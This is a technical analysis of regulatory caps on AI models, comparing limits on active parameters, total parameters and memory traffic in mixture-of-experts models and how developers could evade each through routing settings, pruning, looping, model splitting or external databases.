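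Whether to cap the mean, the maximum or a percentile of compute per token depends on the cap's purpose. A regulator trying to limit total work on a task would want to cap the mean, since multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the total. Capping the maximum is safer for limiting silent reasoning, because a model could do its hardest unwritten step on a single token. Even then, extra experts add little to opaque serial depth. A percentile cap suits neither purpose unless the rule also sets a maximum.

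### A token, a request or a day

A cap on the mean becomes looser as the averaging window gets longer. The table applies a limit of 27 billion active parameters to LongCat-Flash.

| What the limit applies to | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Every token | No token with more than about 8 ordinary experts per layer, averaged over the layers |
| The mean of a 1,000-token request | Up to 661 tokens at 31.3 billion, if the rest use 18.6 billion |
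| The mean of a day's traffic | Every token of some requests at 31.3 billion, if the others use less |
| The 95th percentile of a 1,000-token request | Up to 50 tokens above 27 billion, none above 31.3 billion |

With a limit on each token, Meituan could run 8 ordinary experts every time, as in the fixed model it tested, but it would lose whatever it gains from moving computation between tokens.

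The unmodified LongCat-Flash would often break a per-request limit. Its mean over a broad mix of text is 27 billion, so if requests are spread evenly around that value, about half would exceed it. Meituan could lower the target to 7 ordinary experts, which would reduce the mean to about 26 billion and leave some room for variation. It could also lower the mean by adding filler, since 512 filler tokens at the minimum would offset 1,000 tokens at the maximum. A cap on the mean would not catch this, but a budget for the whole task would, because the filler adds to the total work.

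A daily window would hardly restrict individual requests. If a tenth of the day's tokens ran at 31.3 billion, the other nine-tenths would have to average 26.5 billion, only 2% below the limit. A company could give its most demanding customers the maximum on every token and offset it with a slight reduction for everyone else. Compliance would also depend on who used the service. If traffic shifted from Chinese to English, the average would rise without any change to the model.

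### Thresholds in place of a fixed number of picks

LongCat-Flash still uses at most 12 ordinary experts per token, but some routers have no such limit. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* groups threshold routing with zero-computation experts as ways to separate the choice of experts from the amount of computation.

In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) give every expert its own threshold. A token goes to every expert for which it scores above the threshold, so it may use none, one or many. For each training batch, the software calculates the score that would give an expert its intended share of tokens and moves the threshold slightly towards it. The finished model uses the final thresholds, so each expert receives its intended share only on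 average, over text like the training data.

The researchers trained a model with 2.4 billion total parameters and an average of 561 million active ones. Each layer had a shared expert and 16 routed experts, of which a token used one on average. After 11.2 billion training tokens, the model's loss was 2.620, compared with 2.687 for a similar model with top-k routing. The top-k model would have needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. As in Meituan's test, letting the amount of computation vary between tokens gave a lower loss for the same average computation.

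A cap on the maximum would count far more parameters for this model than a cap on the mean. A token that exceeded every threshold would use all 16 routed experts in each layer, and so nearly all of the 2.4 billion parameters, which is more than four times the mean. The routing rule allows this, though it is very unlikely in practice. A developer could avoid the problem by limiting the number of experts per token.

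On a passage from the maths test GSM8K, this router ran more experts in total across all layers on punctuation, sentence boundaries and numerical results than on common words, whereas LongCat-Flash gives punctuation and numbers less computation in its first layer. The computation this router used rose with difficulty up to tokens of middling loss, then fell for the hardest ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model reasons hardest on tokens with a high active count.

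### When other people's text changes the count

In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores in a batch, up to a fixed number, so all experts do equal work and a token may go to several experts or none.

Suppose one expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from each batch of four, and a user's token scores 0.6. The expert processes that token if the other three score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, but not if they score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. With a fixed threshold of 0.55, the expert would process the token in both cases.

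The other tokens in the batch may belong to other users, so the same request could use a different number of active parameters each time, depending on what else the server was processing. An inspector who repeated a request might not get the same count, and the developer couldn't state the count from the request's text alone. The total for a batch, however, is fixed by design, so a cap on the mean per batch would be simple to meet.

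Expert choice can also work on one text at a time, which removes the dependence on other users. Sun and colleagues call this sequence-level routing. Each expert takes a fixed share of the tokens in the text, so the average compute per token is the same for every text of a given length. This comes closest to enforcing a mean for each request. But an expert has to compare a token with later ones before choosing, and a model that is generating text hasn't produced those tokens yet, a problem that choosing from a larger batch doesn't fully solve.

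One way around the problem is to train with expert choice and switch to thresholds at inference. Sun and colleagues did this without retraining, and it worked well when the training batches were large. The table shows results for their smaller model, which has 575 million total parameters.

| Routing in training | Tokens each expert chose from | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | | 2.893 |
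| Expert choice | About 2,000 (one text) | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | About 8,000 | 2.845 |
| Expert choice | About 64,000 | 2.841 |
| Thresholds | | 2.844 |

With a window of one text, the model did slightly worse than top-k routing. This was partly because of the switch to thresholds, which works less well for a model whose experts learned to choose from a small group of tokens. But the training loss was also higher with the short window, at 2.874 compared with 2.836 for a window of 64,000 tokens. The short-window model was also uneven, running an average of about ten experts per layer on the first token of a text, compared with about two for the threshold model.

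These results suggest that holding average compute per token constant over a short window hurts performance. Expert choice is stricter than a cap on the mean per request, though, because it fixes each expert's load as well as the total. A developer who had to meet only the total would probably lose less performance.

### Skipping half the experts in a finished model

Developers can also change the number of active experts after training. In *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026) converted two finished models that had each run a fixed number of experts per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B had run 8 of 128, and GLM-4.7-Flash had run 4 of 64.

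They added 64 empty options per layer to the first model and 32 to the second. Empty options in LongCat-Flash return the input, but these return zero, which disturbs the output of a finished model less. The router still made the same number of picks, so each empty pick replaced an ordinary expert. The researchers then trained the converted model to imitate the original, first on answers the original had written and then on the original's token-by-token probabilities for answers the converted model had written. An extra term in the training objective pushed the share of empty picks towards 50% without forcing the ordinary experts to share the work equally.

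For comparison, they also halved k, from 8 to 4 and from 4 to 2, and trained those models in the same two stages. The scores are averages over 11 tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| With empty options | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Share of picks that were empty | 51.2% | 53.0% |
| With k halved | 73.0 | 70.9 |

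Skipping about half the experts lowered both models' scores by 0.7 points on average. The conversion took about 30 hours for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 61 hours for GLM-4.7-Flash on eight Nvidia H200 chips, a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

Losses on some hard tests were larger than the average. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 57.1 to 53.2 on a recent set of competitive programming problems, and GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 84.2 to 79.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. But GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 44.4 to 45.6 on the same programming problems. The share of empty picks was related to how uncertain the model was and how much it differed from the original, but not to the task's overall difficulty.

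Halving the experts also doesn't halve the model's total computation, because attention and the other shared parts still run. Lv and colleagues measured a speedup of about 20%. If the method worked equally well on Kimi K3, where routed experts make up just under half of the active parameters, it would lower the mean active parameter count from 104 billion to about 80 billion.

This helps a developer comply with a cap on the mean but not with a cap on the maximum, because the converted models can still run 8 or 4 ordinary experts on a token. Under a cap on the maximum, the developer would have to halve k, which lowered scores by 1.9 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.6 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Under either cap, a developer could train a model above the limit and bring it into compliance within days, with a small average loss of ability.

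### Raising the number again

A model can also use more experts at inference, although the evidence that this helps is weak. Nakamura and colleagues' models showed no lasting improvement from extra experts, but they were trained with a fixed k. A router trained to vary the number of experts might make better use of additional ones, but this would need a separate test.

The active parameter count is easy to raise, whether or not that improves quality. Anyone running LongCat-Flash could lower the biases of the zero-computation experts until the router never picked them. Every token would then use 12 ordinary experts per layer and 31.3 billion active parameters, with no change to any expert's weights. If the router also picked 24 experts per layer instead of 12, the count would rise to about 44 billion. In a model with threshold routing, lowering the thresholds would also raise the count.

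A declared active count therefore describes a model together with its settings. To make the count useful for a cap, the developer would have to declare the maximum and the mean, the text used to measure the mean, the number of picks, and any biases or thresholds in use. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the cap could apply to those settings. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can change the settings, and the declared count no longer limits what they run.

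## What does a cap on total parameters catch, and how can it be evaded?

A cap on total parameters limits how much a model can store, including in its idle experts and lookup tables. It does much less to limit computation, because a developer can use more of the permitted weights on each token or run the same weights several times. A developer can also get under the cap by splitting a system into several models, moving facts into an outside database, or deleting experts after training.

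A model's total parameter count is fixed before it runs. LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters whether its router picks zero or twelve ordinary experts for a token. The total does not depend on the text, the other requests in the batch or the router's settings.

A cap on total parameters also limits growth that a cap on active FLOPs allows, such as the lookup table in Qwen4-35B-A3B, which adds 20.5 billion parameters to the total. Total parameter count is a good predictor of a model's loss. When Liew and colleagues predicted loss from the total count and the sparsity, adding the active count barely improved the fit.

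### A dense model of the same size

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion total parameters and about 32.6 billion active ones. A dense model with the same total would meet any total-parameter cap that Kimi K2 meets, but would do about 32 times as much arithmetic per token (2.1 × 10¹² FLOPs instead of 6.5 × 10¹⁰).

The dense model would take far more compute to train. *Kimi K2* reports that Moonshot AI trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Training the dense model on the same text would take nearly 10²⁶. A developer without that much compute would choose an active share between the two, so the effect of the cap depends on which active share gives the best performance for a fixed number of weights.

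Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, looked for that share. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion. First they tuned the layout of the sparse models, so that a poor design wouldn't weaken their results. Then they varied the active share from about 9% to 58% while keeping total size and training compute fixed. Sparser models need less compute per token, so they processed more text on the same budget. To remove that advantage, they also trained the sparse models on repeated passes through the smaller dataset that the dense model had used.

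The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter models in bits per character, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The dense figures are calculated from the gaps that the paper reports.

| Active share | Same data (114 billion tokens) | Same training compute (about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 0.524 | 0.505 |
| 10.8% | 0.514 | 0.497 |
| 19.1% | 0.501 | 0.487 |
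| 35.0% | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| 50.8% | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| 100% (dense) | 0.481 | 0.492 |

With equal compute, models did best with about 20% of their parameters active, and this was also true of the 7-billion-parameter models. Sparse models beat the dense one when roughly 15% to 48% of their parameters were active. At 20%, the sparse model's margin was only 1.3%, and it had to process 4.6 times as much text to achieve that. With equal data, activating more parameters always helped, although the dense model used over eight times as much compute as the sparsest one.

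Training on repeated text made the sparse models' predictions only slightly worse, and they still beat dense models. Some benchmark scores fell more sharply. After further training on example answers, the 7-billion-parameter model with 20% of its parameters active scored 32.9 on MMLU if its earlier training used only fresh text and 24.6, about the level of guessing, if that training repeated text. Its GSM8K score fell from 15.5 to 11.2. Li and colleagues conclude that repetition has little effect on reasoning, but their reasoning average held up because the score on one test rose from 35.6 to 48.9 while the scores on the other two fell.

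Under a cap on total parameters, a developer short of compute would activate about 20% of the model's parameters, and one with plenty of compute but limited text would activate more. Current large models activate 3% to 6%. If the 20% optimum held at Kimi K2's size, the best design would have about 208 billion active parameters, over six times as many as Kimi K2 has.

That is a long extrapolation from 7 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues accept that the optimum could shift for much larger models. Abnar and colleagues had found that larger models do best with a smaller active share, but Li and colleagues suspect this is because some of those models had too little training. A cap that counts inactive weights gives developers a reason to activate a larger share of them, though the strength of that incentive is less clear.

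### Running the same weights again

Looping also gets more computation out of the permitted weights. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run their layers up to four times per token. These matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

The benefit levels off. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, describe a looped dense model by its effective size, roughly the size of an ordinary model with the same loss:

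$$N_{\text{eff}} = N + \kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/\kappa_2}\right)$$

N is the number of weights, N_loop is the number in the repeated layers, R is the number of passes, and κ₁ and κ₂ are constants fitted to experiments. Each pass adds less than the one before, and the total gain never exceeds κ₁N_loop. Adding experts raises this limit because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass.

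Chen and colleagues also used their fitted rule to choose designs for a fixed training budget and a fixed amount of memory for weights. The memory limit works like a cap on total size. They chose a model that loops, running its layers twice, for 3 gigabytes, and one with more experts and no looping for 10 gigabytes. A strict cap on total parameters would therefore make looping more attractive.

Their largest test compared a looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters to an ordinary sparse model with 2.9 billion, trained with the same compute. With four passes, the looped model did about as well on reasoning (31.5 against 29.8 on BBH, and 41.5 against 42.9 on GSM8K) but used 1.5 times as much compute per token. On TriviaQA it scored 27.1, against 39.8 for the sparse model. Part of that gap could come from training data, since the looped model was trained on about 3 trillion tokens and the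 sparse model on about 6 trillion.

Zhu and colleagues separated storage from reasoning more cleanly. They had small models memorise made-up biographies of up to 500,000 people, then measured how many bits each had learned. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, a figure that *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) traces to earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. But on the hardest set of nested arithmetic problems, which the models had to solve without written steps, two layers run six times got 78.0% right, compared with 7.5% for the same two layers run once and 34.8% for twelve separate layers. Looping can therefore help a developer evade the limit a parameter cap places on reasoning, but not the limit it places on stored facts.

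### Moving the facts outside

The developer can keep facts in a database instead. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to do this from the start. To look up a fact, the model produces a special marker, and the software searches the database using the model's internal state at that point. The software then inserts the best match into the text, and the model continues writing. The researchers left the facts out of the training loss, so training did not reward the model for memorising them.

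On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, this small model scored about as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its database had about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with web text added. These entries don't count as parameters, although the model computes a list of numbers as the search key for each one. Even at 100 numbers per key, the larger database would hold 220 billion numbers, about 600 times the number of weights in the model. If an Engram table inside the model held that many numbers, all of them would count toward the cap.

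Smaller databases may be enough. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that storing one token of text per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest benefit observed. A model also doesn't have to be large to use the text it retrieves. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to use facts supplied in the text stops improving beyond a certain model size, while recall of facts from the weights continues to depend on size.

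A database of readable text gives a regulator one advantage over weights, because an inspector can search it and order particular entries removed. A cap on total parameters would not by itself give the inspector the power to do this.

### One system, several models

If a cap applies to each model separately, a developer can evade it by putting several models behind a dispatcher, a small program that sends each request to the most suitable one. The models can share a starting point and then specialise.

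Splitting a sparse model this way wastes little of the allowance. Kimi K3 has about 2.72 trillion weights in its routed experts and 55 billion in the parts that run on every token. Under a cap of 1 trillion, three models could each have a full copy of those 55 billion weights and a third of the expert weights, about 907 billion, for a total of about 962 billion. All three would comply, and together they would have as many expert weights as Kimi K3.

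The separate models would probably be less capable than the original. Kimi K3's router can choose among all 896 experts for every token and in every layer, while the dispatcher makes one choice for a whole request. A question that needed both chemistry and law might go to a model that covered only one of them. Each model would also have to learn grammar and common knowledge in its own experts, leaving less room for specialised material. The dispatcher could make up for some of the missing expertise by passing drafts between models, but this would take more computation.

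To prevent splitting, a regulator could add up the distinct weights of all the models a single request can reach. Identical copies on different servers would count once, since they store nothing new.

### Deleting experts after training

The cap might also apply only to the model that a company finally runs. The company could then train a larger model and prune it, which means deleting whole experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, choose which ones to delete by giving each expert j the score

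$$S_j = \text{average of } g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert \text{ over the tokens sent to expert } j$$

where g_j(x) is the router's weight for the expert and ‖E_j(x)‖ is the length of its output as a vector. If an expert receives two tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and outputs of length 4 and 2, its score is (2.0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.3. The experts with the lowest scores go. Because the average covers only the tokens an expert receives, a specialist that the router seldom picks can still score highly.

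Lasby and colleagues pruned Kimi K2 this way, without any training afterwards.

| Test | All experts | A quarter removed | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Tool use | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Removing half of Kimi K2's experts leaves about 0.5 trillion parameters, so Moonshot AI could have met a cap at half the model's size with hardly any loss in coding but a large loss elsewhere.

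The abilities that survive pruning depend on the sample of text used to score the experts. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web text, coding ability collapsed, and in several models it fell to zero. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports a similar collapse in smaller models that lost only a quarter of their experts. Two of them solved 21% and 52% of 500 programming problems before pruning, and neither solved more than 1.2% afterward.

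The damage can also be hard to notice. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 36.0 to 19.0 billion parameters, choosing which experts to remove by scoring them mainly on coding text. The model's score stayed at about 89% on one set of Python problems and fell by 4.5 points on another, but its perplexity on general conversation more than doubled, from 5.2 to 12.0. Jha also found that the best scoring method for this model was significantly worse than a rival on a Gemma model, so a developer would need to test the methods on each model separately.

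Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, removed a quarter of the experts from gpt-oss-20b. With Lasby and colleagues' method, the model's score on competition mathematics fell only from 76.7 to 73.3, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 64.5 to 47.7. A method designed to protect the worst-affected subject kept GPQA Diamond at 65.5, while competition mathematics fell to 63.3. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) pruned models for biomedical use and found that general ability declined steadily as more experts were removed. The gpt-oss model's scores fell by 32.4% on average when an eighth of its experts were removed.

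These results about stored experts suggest that a single task may need only half of a model's stored weights, while a general-purpose model uses most of them across its tasks. Running fewer experts per token harms performance in a different way. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, when run with two experts per token instead of eight, kept 60.4% of its score on knowledge questions but only 13.5% on mathematics and code.

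Pruning a large model to fit under the cap only partly evades it, because the pruned model retains less knowledge. But the developer chooses what to remove, and could keep the knowledge that worried the regulator. The developer could also prune one large model into several specialists, each under the cap, and use a dispatcher to route queries among them, which would preserve much of the original. Capping the model's size during training as well as in use would prevent this.

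### Parameters or bytes?

Kimi K2's weights take up about 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each and 0.52 terabytes at 4 bits. A cap on parameters treats the two versions as equal. A cap on bytes would let a developer store four times as many weights by switching from 16 bits to 4.

Jha compared a pruned model with the full model stored at lower precision, using the same amount of memory for each. When the full model fitted at 3 bits per weight or more, it was never worse than the pruned model, and it was significantly better on one of the two coding tests. The pruned model did better only when the full model had to be stored at less than 3 bits per weight. That advantage may be fragile, because the penalty for 2-bit storage disappeared when each model was given the errors from its code and a second attempt.

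Under a cap on bytes, developers would tend to store weights at 3 or 4 bits each. The cap would then work much like a cap on parameters, except that each advance in compression would allow more parameters.

Developers can both remove experts and store the remaining weights at lower precision. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model cut from 256 experts per layer to 64 and stored at about 2 bits per weight. The resulting file is 11.62 gibibytes, about a twentieth of the full model's size at 16 bits. This much shrinking made the model fail on difficult coding problems, where it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

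A model's size in bytes limits how much it can store, but training may use only a small part of that capacity. Zhu and colleagues' small models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. If other models do the same, cutting 16-bit weights to 8 bits halves the bytes without necessarily removing any facts, so parameter count is a better measure of knowledge than bytes. How much knowledge is lost at 4 bits would have to be measured directly.

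A cap on total parameters should count each weight that the model uses in its arithmetic, however the file stores it. Software often packs eight 4-bit weights into one 32-bit number, so a rule that counted stored numbers would understate such a model's size by a factor of eight.

### What counts as one model?

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a finished model behaves. The usual kind adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For an m-by-n matrix, an adapter of rank r adds r(m + n) weights. A rank-8 adapter for one of Kimi K3's 3,584-by-3,072 expert matrices adds about 53,000 weights, or 0.5% of the matrix's size.

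One adapter adds little to the total, but a server can keep hundreds and choose among them for each request. Two hundred adapters of this size would hold about as many weights as the model itself. If the developer instead merges an adapter into the model's weights, the count doesn't change. A rule that counts all the weights a single request could use would include every adapter available to the server's dispatcher, but would add nothing for adapters already merged.

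A cap meant to limit knowledge could leave out drafting models, which guess text for the main model to check. With the standard checking method, the final text follows the same probabilities as if the main model had written it alone, so the drafting model adds speed but no knowledge. That reason for the exemption would no longer apply if a looser check accepted some of the drafting model's own choices.

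Even a single download can have more than one total parameter count. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B includes a drafting component with its own copies of the experts. Jha, who left this component out of the pruned versions, notes that the reference software ignores it when loading the model. A rule would have to state whether the total includes everything in the file or only the weights that can affect an answer.

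### Does the cap penalise cheap designs?

Developers build sparse models largely because they cost less to train and run for a given level of ability, and a cap on total parameters removes part of that advantage. Under a cap at Kimi K2's size, a developer might replace a model that uses 32.6 billion weights per token with one that uses 208 billion, spending more electricity and money on every answer. This incentive works against a regulator's aim if the aim is to limit total work or silent reasoning.

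A regulator who wants to limit a model's knowledge can accept that drawback. Extra active weights and repeated passes don't create more room for facts, so neither the dense model nor the looped one seriously evades a cap with this purpose.

Splitting a system into several models and connecting a model to an outside database remain serious ways to evade the cap, because both give users more knowledge without making any one model larger. The regulator would have to count all the weights a request can reach and set separate rules for databases, which can hold far more facts than a small model's weights.

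## What would a cap on memory traffic measure?

A cap on memory traffic would limit the bytes a server moves from memory to its processors for each token. That number depends as much on how a company runs a model as on the model. A server running Kimi K3 reads about 134 gigabytes of weights per token when it serves one user, but only about 1.4 gigabytes per token when it processes 1,024 tokens together. It does the same amount of arithmetic with the weights per token in both cases. A company could therefore meet the cap by processing more tokens together, without changing the model.

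### Waiting for weights

A model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the chip has to fetch each weight it uses from memory, and it can multiply much faster than it can fetch. In an article written when GPT-4o was current, the research group Epoch AI explained how to find the batch size at which fetching and multiplying take equal time.

Suppose each weight takes up 2 bytes, the chip fetches β bytes and does F FLOPs per second, and the batch contains B tokens. Fetching one weight takes 2/β seconds. Using it on every token takes 2B/F seconds, at 2 FLOPs per token. The two times are equal when

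$$B = \frac{F}{\beta}$$

which is about 300 for Nvidia's H100 chip. With a single token, fetching a weight takes about 300 times as long as using it, and the processor spends almost all its time waiting.

When reading a prompt, by contrast, the model already has all the tokens and can process them together. A 1,000-token prompt is therefore a batch of 1,000 by itself, and arithmetic usually limits the speed.

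In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert has its own, smaller batch. Kimi K3 picks one in 56 of its routed experts, so in a batch of B tokens an average expert receives B/56. To give each expert 300 tokens, the server would need a batch of nearly 17,000. (Storing the experts at 4 bits lowers that number, because there are fewer bytes to fetch.)

### The traffic for one token

The traffic per token has two parts, one that the batch shares and one that it doesn't:

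$$M(B) \approx \frac{A + D(B)\,P}{B} + C$$

Here A is the size in bytes of the weights that every token uses, P is the size of one routed expert summed over all layers, and D(B) is the average number of distinct routed experts the batch uses in each layer. The server reads these weights once per step, however many tokens use them, so the memory traffic per token falls as the batch grows.

C is the stored context, the numbers that attention keeps for every earlier token. Each conversation has its own stored context, so C usually doesn't change with batch size. C can be large. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per earlier token in each of its 61 layers, so at 16 bits per number, a text of 128,000 tokens adds about 9 gigabytes to the traffic for every new token.

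To work out D(B), assume that the router is equally likely to pick any expert and that each token's picks don't depend on the others'. A token then skips a given expert with probability 1 − k/E. All B tokens skip it with probability (1 − k/E)^B, and only then can the server leave that expert in memory. Adding up over the E experts gives

$$D(B) = E\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^{B}\right)$$

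With four experts and k = 2, for example, a token skips a given expert half the time, and two tokens both skip it a quarter of the time. A batch of two therefore needs three of the four experts on average, or 1.5 expert reads per token instead of 2.

For Kimi K3, E is 896 and k is 16. The last column below assumes 4 bits per weight for the routed experts and 16 bits for everything else, and it leaves out the stored context.

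| Tokens in the batch | Distinct experts per layer | Expert reads per token | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 134 gigabytes |
| 64 | 613 | 9.6 | 16 gigabytes |
| 256 | 887 | 3.5 | 5.7 gigabytes |
| 1,024 | 896 | 0.9 | 1.4 gigabytes |

For the same arithmetic per token, a model reads 18 times less expert-weight data per token in a batch of 1,024 than in a batch of one. Counting all the weights, the difference is more than 90-fold, because the parts that always run account for most of the traffic at a batch of one, and all the tokens in a larger batch share a single read of them.

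As batch size grows, weight traffic per token falls more slowly in Kimi K3 than in a dense model. A batch of 64 would cut it 64-fold in a dense model but cuts it only about eightfold in Kimi K3, because the 64 tokens together need over two-thirds of the experts in each layer.

Batch size also determines whether memory traffic more closely resembles a count of active parameters or of total parameters. With one token, the server reads only the active weights, so a traffic cap works like a cap on active parameters measured in bytes. In a batch of 1,024, it reads every weight at every step, and each token's share is the total size divided by 1,024. Adding experts to Kimi K3 would raise the traffic for the large batch but not for the single token. A rule that didn't fix the batch size would let the company running the model choose which count the cap resembled.

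#### Uneven routing

In practice, routers pick some experts more often than others, which lowers memory traffic because more tokens share experts that the server is already fetching. If 96 popular experts in each layer of Kimi K3 received half of all picks and the other 800 shared the rest, a batch of 64 tokens would need about 475 distinct experts instead of 613, or 7.4 expert reads per token instead of 9.6. With 1,024 tokens the difference disappears, because the router almost certainly picks even an unpopular expert for at least one token.

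Tokens on the same subject may also tend to pick the same experts, which would further reduce the bytes read from memory. But reading fewer bytes doesn't always make a model faster, because when the experts sit on different chips, the chips with popular experts have more tokens to process and the other chips have to wait.

### Sparse models against dense ones

Epoch AI estimated how large a dense model would have to be to cost as much to run as a sparse one. Its main example was GPT-4, which it assumed had 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts per layer, two of them active.

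GPT-4 cost about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters when it read prompts or generated text slowly in large batches, because arithmetic was the limit. When it generated text quickly on short texts, three other factors mattered more. Its memory traffic matched that of a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, its number of layers matched one with about 400 billion, and its communication between chips matched one with about 635 billion. Epoch AI took a weighted average of these figures, with half the weight on memory traffic, and got about 950 billion. As a rule of thumb, a model that runs one in eight of its experts costs as much to run quickly on short texts as a dense model half its total size.

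The weights in that average are a judgement about how much each cost matters, so the result is rough, but it suggests that memory traffic accounts for only part of the cost of generating text quickly. In that setting, sparse models were cheaper than dense models of the same total size mainly because they had fewer layers and needed less communication.

Communication between chips also pushes fast services towards small batches. Epoch AI calculated times for a dense 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. At a batch of 300, exchanging data for the feed-forward layers alone would take 2.7 milliseconds per step, on top of about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic. A provider that wanted faster replies would have to use smaller batches, which would raise its memory traffic per token. A traffic cap could therefore restrict a fast service while allowing a slow one that ran the same model.

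#### The AMD study

*The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026), by two researchers at the chip company AMD, compares sparse models with dense models of equal quality. It defines s as k/E, the fraction of experts each token uses, and q as the size of the dense model divided by the size of the sparse model's active part. In a large batch, the sparse model reads all its weights at each step, while the dense model reads only qs times as many, so the sparse model moves 1/(qs) times the weight bytes per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts per token, so with q = 5, a value based on earlier results, it moves 6.4 times as many weight bytes per token as a dense model of equal quality.

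Idle experts also take up memory that could hold the stored context of more conversations, so the sparse model must use a slightly smaller batch. The table shows estimated results for DeepSeek-V3 on 64 chips when each model uses the largest batch that fits.

| Length of text (tokens) | DeepSeek-V3's batch | Dense model's batch | How many times faster the dense model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1 |
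| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3 |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 30 | 33 | 4.2 |
| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3 |

At 1,000 tokens, the dense model's advantage comes from communication between chips, which a cap on memory traffic wouldn't count. At 128,000 tokens, it comes almost entirely from memory traffic.

These figures come from a cost model that the researchers did not check by running DeepSeek-V3 on hardware, and two of its assumptions matter a good deal. The first is the size of the dense model. Multiplying q, which is 5 here, by k/E and by the total size gives 105 billion parameters. But this underestimates the active parameters, because attention and the shared experts always run. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and five times 37 billion is 185 billion. The sparse model would then move only 3.6 times as many weight bytes as the dense one.

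The second concerns the stored context, which adds the same traffic to both models. With 8-bit weights, a context of 128,000 tokens and the batch sizes in the table, DeepSeek-V3 would read about 2.8 gigabytes of weights per token, and the 105-billion-parameter model about 0.4. DeepSeek-V3's dimensions imply another 9 gigabytes of context for each model, which brings the totals to about 11.8 and 9.4 gigabytes. By that calculation, the sparse model moves only about 25% more bytes per token, far too little to explain a 4.5-fold difference in speed.

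Longer texts leave room for fewer conversations in a batch, so DeepSeek-V3's weight traffic per token would rise about 130-fold between texts of 1,000 and 128,000 tokens. A traffic cap would have to specify a text length to account for this increase as well as for the traffic from the context itself.

### Sparsity when hardware time counts

A cap on active FLOPs gives developers an incentive to make models as sparse as they can. Memory and communication demands favor less sparsity, and Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), researchers at Amazon, measured how strongly they do so in training in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. They define sparsity as the share of a model's parameters that stay idle on a token, which differs from the share of idle experts. They fitted a formula for the loss to roughly 150 training runs with models of up to 79 billion total parameters, then combined it with a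 detailed estimate of how efficiently chips can train each design.

With a fixed budget of training FLOPs, predicted loss fell as models became sparser, up to the sparsest design the data covered, in which 98.5% of parameters were idle. But sparser models used the chips less efficiently. On 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the densest.

When Sarkar and colleagues fixed the number of chips and days instead, the best design was less sparse. For 32 chips and five days, its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. For budgets of 128 to 1,024 chips and 10 to 40 days, the best models left between 91.5% and 96.3% of their parameters idle, with no trend towards more sparsity as the budget grew. Kimi K3 leaves 96.3% idle and Kimi K2 96.9%, so developers seem to have settled near the top of that range.

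The predictions for the larger budgets extend far beyond the training runs they are based on, so Sarkar and colleagues tested them by training four models with up to 250 billion total parameters. The models' order of efficiency on the chips matched the prediction. The ranking of two of the models also depended on the measure used. A model with 126 billion total parameters and small experts learned more per FLOP for much of the run, while one with 250 billion and larger experts did better per hour of hardware late in the run, though the final differences were within the noise.

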